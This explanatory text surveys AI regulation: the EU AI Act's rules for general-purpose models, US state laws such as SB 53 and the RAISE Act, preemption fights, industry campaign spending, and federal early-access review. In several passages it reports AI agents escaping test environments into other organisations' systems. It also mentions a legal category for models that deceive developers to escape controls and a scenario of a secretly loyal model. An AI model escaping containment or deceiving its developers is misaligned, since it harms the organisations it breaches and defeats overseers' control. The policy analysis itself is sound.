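The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and left most other AI alone. This approach suited software with one purpose, but the models behind ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, could serve almost any purpose. Legislators therefore added rules for general-purpose models themselves.

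In the European Commission's text, *Article 53* requires every developer of such a model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. The first two duties do not apply to a model with published weights that anyone may freely use and alter, unless it poses "systemic risk".

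Systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number:

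training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text needs 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

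The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. If the operations needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, the rate that Goldstein and Salib cite for costs, then after 16 months a developer could match a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations using only 9 × 10^24, and so escape the presumption. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* allows the Commission to designate a model individually or change the threshold, but the Commission would first have to notice the problem.

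### The code of practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks are acceptable. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers had not signed it either.

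A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act, and must use some other adequate means to show the Commission that it does, which could well be more work. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show compliance, but not a legal presumption that they have complied.

Signatories to the code agree to develop, use or sell a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the code resembles the pledge to pause that Anthropic weakened in 2026. But the Commission can demand to see how a company reached its judgement, and no outsider had that power over Anthropic's pledge.

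### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask a developer to reduce a risk. *Article 93* also lets it ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

The European Commission's right to inspect AI models is unusually broad. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand the weights, the source code and any level of access that the developer's staff have. The Commission can also appoint outside experts and make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors were testing. If these powers work as written, European officials can inspect a model instead of learning about it mainly from the company that sells it, as American congressional committees often do.

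The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Company's annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |

The maximum fine for the smallest company in the table is 15% of its turnover, five times the share for the largest, but the Commission must keep each fine proportionate. A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

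Keeping a product off the market would hurt a large developer more than a fine. The Commission can do this in an emergency, before it opens formal proceedings, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. In theory, it could act within days.

### Companies and governments in the drafting

OpenAI lobbied EU officials on the Act in 2022, telling them that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, according to documents that *Time* magazine obtained and published in June 2023. *Time* found that several changes OpenAI wanted later appeared in the Parliament's text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time.

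Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and 1 with academics. An imbalance like this makes regulatory capture more likely, though the number of meetings does not prove influence, and companies have information that officials need.

The biggest threat to the rules on general-purpose models came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that initially carried no penalties. France and Germany both had young AI developers to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned against strict rules.

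The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties and mostly got them in the December 2023 deal. The governments got a code of practice as a way to comply and a threshold high enough to spare most European developers at the time. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered legislators who had heard that lighter rules would help Europe become independent of American technology.

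### Washington and the Digital Omnibus

American officials began pressing the EU over its technology rules soon after President Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance said in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. In August Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

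In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but that November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

Parliament and the Council adopted the delay on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before most high-risk duties would have begun.

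| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, policing and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready on time. This is a genuine reason, since companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. The law also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

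American pressure probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. Washington had most reason to dislike the rules on general-purpose models, because they bind mainly American companies, but the Commission's powers to enforce those rules began on schedule. The delayed rules affect thousands of European businesses and public bodies. Still, the threats may have made a delay more attractive to the Commission, which was trying to protect European exports.

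The delay most hurts citizens dealing with their own governments. The listed high-risk uses include software that helps a public authority decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A risk model like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits affair would not face the duties for such uses until December 2027. A simple calculation like Robodebt's might never face them, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

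### The first inquiries

In the summer of 2026, just as the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Google reported a similar incident in September.

In late August the Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act by sending questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests concerned security, outside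 evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, about seven months before the planned investigation was reported. The Commission was not to blame for most of that time, since it heard about the incident in July at the earliest and could not compel answers until August. By then the companies had the incidents under control, so the inquiries did not stop the agents, though they can punish a failure or prevent another.

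### The research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission may therefore have no case if an agent escaped from a test of an unreleased model, a view Constantin attributes to some lawyers.

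The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. The agents reached real companies, but this is a weak argument that the exemption does not apply, because the companies running the agents intended to keep them inside the laboratory.

A better argument relies on the duty to assess systemic risks, including those from a model's development. The code of practice applies that duty to the model's entire life, including before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to explain why the duty covers development when the exemption seems to exclude development from the law.

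Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a way to reconcile these provisions. Under this reading, the Act does not cover the testing of a model before the company puts it to work. The Act applies once staff use the model for real tasks, even if no customer can buy it, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. An agent might therefore be exempt during a security test but would be covered when writing the company's software.

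Whether the model was already on sale also matters, because the testing exemption ends at release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report its incident under the Act but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

A broad exemption for internal use would leave a large gap. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and developers increasingly use their strongest models to build the next ones. Forethought's scenario of a secretly loyal model also begins inside a company, long before release. Legislators could close the gap by adding a sentence that expressly covers internal use, as California's law does.

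### Staff, speed and foreign companies

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. This is a respectable start for a public body, but the office questioned more than 30 companies in its first month of enforcement, so its safety unit had little more than one person per company.

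The AI Office can get help from a panel of 60 independent experts and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel may be more valuable than extra inspectors, since insiders revealed much of what the public knows about DOGE. The Digital Omnibus gave the office more systems to supervise and said it should have adequate staff, but left funding to later budgets.

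The law has been slow to take effect. More than five years passed between the Commission's first draft and the start of enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement could be slow too. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under another law, the Digital Services Act (Euronews, 2026), about two years after opening the case. A leading developer might replace its best model several times in two years.

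The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and the Commission calculates fines from their worldwide turnover. The size of the European market gives companies a strong reason to comply.

Developers can instead stay out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new version of its Llama models from the EU because of uncertainty about European regulation. Similarly, a withdrawal order can keep a model from European customers, but the developer can go on using it in California. The American order of June 2026 shut down two Anthropic models worldwide, and the Commission has no comparable power over a company based abroad. It also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

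The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington. An official who wants to fine an American company needs the support of colleagues who may be trying to avoid a tariff. A separate regulator whose head the Commission could not dismiss would be better protected from this pressure, although the United States could still threaten the EU as a whole. Besides tariffs, it could threaten to order American companies to stop supplying the European governments that rely on them.

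### Too weak or too strict?

People who find the Act too weak can point to the escaped agents. In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called current safeguards "entirely inadequate". Soares also reports that Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, and that Altman and Musk backed the idea. The Commission can act against a particular model, but the Act gives it no clear power to order a slowdown and no general authority over how fast companies train new models.

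The Act also excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon even if it had happened in Europe. This is because national governments keep responsibility for their own security. Their parliaments and courts would therefore have to control the uses that most worry Forethought and Rozenshtein.

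Other critics say the Act drives away investment and burdens companies that are already behind. In the Digital Omnibus, the EU concedes part of this, describing the cost of complying with the high-risk rules as higher than expected. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) adds that the Act treats regulation as a continuing experiment, which makes the rules less stable. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline before it was moved have some reason to agree.

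The complaint is much less convincing for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies already held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024, before any duty under the Act applied, so the Act cannot have created that lead. Testing a model and writing a risk assessment also cost little compared with training a model above the threshold, which the Commission estimates takes tens of millions of euros. Mistral probably loses more from expensive computing and a shortage of investors than from these rules.

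## US state laws, federal preemption and the industry's campaign money

Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI like the EU's, so several states have written their own. Some AI companies and investors have asked the federal government to override these laws and have spent heavily against politicians who support them. As of December 2026, the main state laws have survived, although they are much weaker than the original bills.

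### California's first attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, reports that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

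OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was probably not his main reason, because the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold and exempts lower-revenue companies from most of its requirements.

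### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts, and Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53 (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The title of a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), sums up the law's approach, in which companies choose how to manage their risks and disclose what they do, and public bodies check their claims.

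The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model;
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally;
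- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. A company can write a lenient framework, but it breaks the law if it ignores the framework or misleads the public about following it. If Anthropic weakens its safety policy again, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

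New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law closely resembles SB 53. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in mid-2026, but it also requires outside audits, which New York and California considered and dropped.

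| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
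| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The threshold in all three is ten times the EU's. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would fall under the EU's strictest rules but neither state's. The fines are also much smaller. A company with a turnover of €30 billion risks a fine of up to €900 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California.

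### The first test of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far.

A more serious test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

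California's reading is defensible, because the agents apparently injured nobody. But a reporting law is most useful when it covers near misses, which give a government time to act before anyone dies. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill.

Even when a company reports an incident, the public may not learn which company it was. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymous. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so the law offers little protection against the military and surveillance uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

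### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even the moratorium's leading supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed in December.

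President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order that month, he created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones.

The order cannot repeal a state law. Under the Constitution a federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, but the order is not a statute. The task force must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with a federal statute, violates free speech or places too heavy a burden on trade between states. The trade argument is difficult to win, since in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers keep pigs even though it applied to pork from every other state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards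 preemption since the order.

Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law, which covers discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The case does not seem to have settled how far the order reaches, since in August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG still described challenges to state AI laws under the order as a possibility. The threat to funding may matter more than the lawsuits, because a state can lose money without a judge ruling against its law.

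In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, large developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December nobody had formally introduced it.

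The draft at least offered federal rules to replace the state ones. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, which is much worse for anyone who wants AI companies to face some legal limit.

### Who paid for the campaigns

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its other biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It had raised $75.1 million by the end of March 2026, according to federal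 filings that the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform collected.

Public First, a rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's gift can still help with elections indirectly, because money that pays for a group's other work lets it raise election money from other donors.

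Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle. That figure excludes state elections, where Meta concentrated its money. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own committees to help state candidates friendly to the industry. The state spending attracted much less attention than the congressional races, but it may prove the better investment because state legislatures wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

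The filings do not always show where the money ended up. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The races they entered

Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the industry is spending money to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. The industry's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

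Bores came second in the Democratic primary in June. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and rebuffed both camps. Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of regulation.

| Race in 2026 | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois 2nd District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Lost |
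| Illinois 8th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future for Melissa Bean | Won |
| North Carolina 4th District, Democratic primary | Public First for Valerie Foushee | Won |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Bores, Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate, general election | Leading the Future for Darline Graham, $4.8 million | Lost |

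The results of the first three races come from a tally by the news site Transformer. In another Illinois primary, La Shawn Ford won even though a crypto super PAC spent nearly $2.5 million attacking him, Fortune (2026) reported. Ford had supported state rules on AI and cryptocurrency.

Ads funded by AI super PACs often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online ad campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior", so voters persuaded by either message were not expressing an opinion about AI regulation.

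By autumn the industry had become cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest of those races, for South Carolina's Senate seat, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, before Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

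### Did the money work?

Political committees' success rates are a poor guide to their influence because committees choose which races to enter. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that served as a model for the AI committees, won 91% of its races overall but only 56% of the competitive ones. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* by Molly White (2026), who tracks political spending by technology companies.

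Defeats are just as hard to interpret. Most Republicans whom either AI camp backed in the closest races lost, but Republicans generally did badly that year. Bores lost even though nearly twice as much was spent for him as against him, and nobody can know how he would have done if neither network had spent anything. He told the Intercept that the fight "really served to elevate the issue of AI". To measure the money's effect, researchers would need to compare similar candidates with and without it, and a few dozen hand-picked races do not allow that.

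Election results also don't show how many legislators dropped a bill because they feared the industry would target them as it had Bores. This deterrence could be the industry's biggest gain, since it doesn't have to spend money against legislators who back down. Some were clearly not deterred, because California legislators introduced much tougher AI bills a month after the election.

Donations can also buy access to people who will win anyway. Citation Needed, White's tracker, lists about $109,000 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,000 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both held safe seats, but party leaders help decide which bills reach a vote, so these sums may matter more than millions spent on advertising.

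### What voters wanted

Polls suggest that most Americans favour regulation. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far.

These answers do not show how much voters care. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) observes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterms. Voters cared much more about data centres, and opposed them in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this opposition with helping to shape key races. But a data centre affects a neighbourhood's electricity, water and noise, so someone can vote against one without having any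 view on SB 53.

Even so, the result gives some hope that voters can still act while governments need them. The industry had far more money than its opponents in most races but has not made light regulation popular. Turning public opinion into law is harder, because Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes.

### State suits against OpenAI

States can also sue AI companies under laws that are not specific to AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections"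 and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

This approach has some advantages over SB 53. An attorney general who alleges deception does not have to show that 50 people died or that a model exceeded a computation threshold. Both sides in a lawsuit must usually hand over relevant documents, so the cases may reveal what OpenAI knew about the risks and when. Preemption is also less of a threat, because the Great American AI Act would suspend laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models and would probably leave ordinary consumer protection law in place.

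However, lawsuits start only after someone has been hurt, and they are slow. The parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025, 14 months before the eight states acted. A suit over harm to users would also do little about a model a company uses only internally, or about a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

### Do safety rules favour large companies?

Critics of AI regulation often say the leading companies want it because it will protect them from competitors. Bolt (2026) makes this argument in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, published on the conservative site Townhall. The argument fits Stigler's account of regulatory capture.

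Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, and one with $30 billion would spend less than 0.02%. If the law also required a licence before training, a new company might have to pay these costs before it earned anything.

The state laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting lower-revenue companies from their main duties. A small company that trains a model above the threshold only has to publish basic information, avoid misleading statements about its risks, and report serious incidents.

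Industry groups also resisted SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter and two industry groups as opponents, while three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Anthropic's support could be sincere, self-interested or both, but if the rules mainly protected large companies, more of those companies should have wanted them.

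The evidence that the industry weakened the rules is stronger. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators removed safety and liability provisions from SB 53 after technology companies lobbied. CSIS finds a pattern across the states: the strictest bills failed, and those that mirrored what companies already did became law. This is also a form of capture, but the remedy is stronger rules rather than the fewer rules that Bolt's version calls for.

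Another risk is that the same few experts advise everyone. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another member of the group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Hiring such people gives the state knowledge it badly needs, but experts who hope for a job at an AI company may be reluctant to antagonise one.

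### Are fifty sets of rules unworkable?

In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer object that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the rest of the country. They have a point about democracy, because a Texan cannot vote for California's legislators but will use models that developers built to comply with California's law.

The practical complaint about differing state laws is weaker for frontier models, because only three states have passed frontier safety laws and the three are very similar. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to meet the strictest common standard everywhere, which would create something close to a single national rule. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Even AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),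 from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

The complaint is more convincing for the hundreds of other AI bills that states have introduced, on subjects from hiring to chatbots. A small company that sells recruitment software may struggle to comply with conflicting definitions of discrimination, and it cannot spread the cost of compliance over billions in revenue as OpenAI can.

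The frontier laws may also diverge soon. On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies may devote to using AI for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses both, but says he would not have supported a bill like SB 27 a year earlier for fear that the state would implement it badly. The Great American AI Act, if adopted as written, could conflict with some of the new proposals, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Limits this strict would work better in a national law, since a company could move research out of California more easily than out of the country. But if Congress suspends state laws before agreeing on a strong replacement, the states will lose the leverage that has made companies want a national law.

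## Federal review of new models without a statute

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but during 2026 the Trump administration gained a say over new models through testing agreements with developers, an executive order on early access, safety pledges from six companies, and export controls on two models. All but the export controls are officially voluntary. The leading companies have mostly complied, partly because the government can hurt them in other ways if they refuse.

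### From testing agreements to an executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests the capabilities and security of frontier models but cannot block their release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give its predecessor access to new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with the Trump administration in May 2026, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports.

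This was a change of direction for President Trump. On his first day back in office, he had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which seems to be why some of Trump's officials came to believe they needed to see such models early.

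Trump was due to sign a new order in May but cancelled the signing because he thought the order too burdensome. He signed a revised version on 2 June, after officials cut the longest review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, said the text was otherwise almost identical to the draft Trump had refused to sign.

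### How early access works

The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) as Executive Order 14409, is mainly about hacking. Tom's Hardware reports that three agencies must build a classified test of models' hacking ability: the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the standards institute that houses CAISI. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then go through these steps:

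1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" outside government receive the model.
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. It releases the model generally, on a date the order does not fix.

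Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Officials had until 1 August to work out the details, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. They finished the framework that month but withheld it from the public.

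Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation at the Abundance Institute, thought the order might improve on the earlier informal dealings. But he pointed out that it sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's advice on which partners may have it after the 30 days. A review of "up to 30 days" could therefore take much longer.

### The models the government restricted

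Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected organisations, so they could fix flaws in their own software. The government reportedly vetoed some of the organisations Anthropic wanted to add, before any order gave the government a formal role in choosing them.

The clearest restriction was the Commerce Department's export order in June, which led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. Commerce's power to demand export licences comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so the order affected Anthropic's domestic business too.

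The executive had a statute it could use, but Congress wrote it to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, not to decide which AI models Americans may use. The Act also exempts export decisions from the usual public consultation and most court review, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. Trump's administration used a licence requirement to take two AI models off the market in the same month that he signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models.

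The government has less power over foreign developers. American and British officials tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, but they could not have stopped its developer from publishing the weights.

Outsiders cannot tell which other models the government has reviewed or delayed, because both the threshold and the framework are secret. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, said the order was meant for models that make a leap in hacking ability, as Mythos did, not for each small update. If officials follow that reading, they will review only a few models a year. But they could change the threshold without telling the public.

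### How voluntary is it?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. The government has several ways to press a company that declines. The Pentagon can take its business elsewhere, and Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, warned that companies that want federal work will have to take part. The Commerce Department can require export licences. Anthropic had faced both an export order and a supply-chain designation by the end of June.

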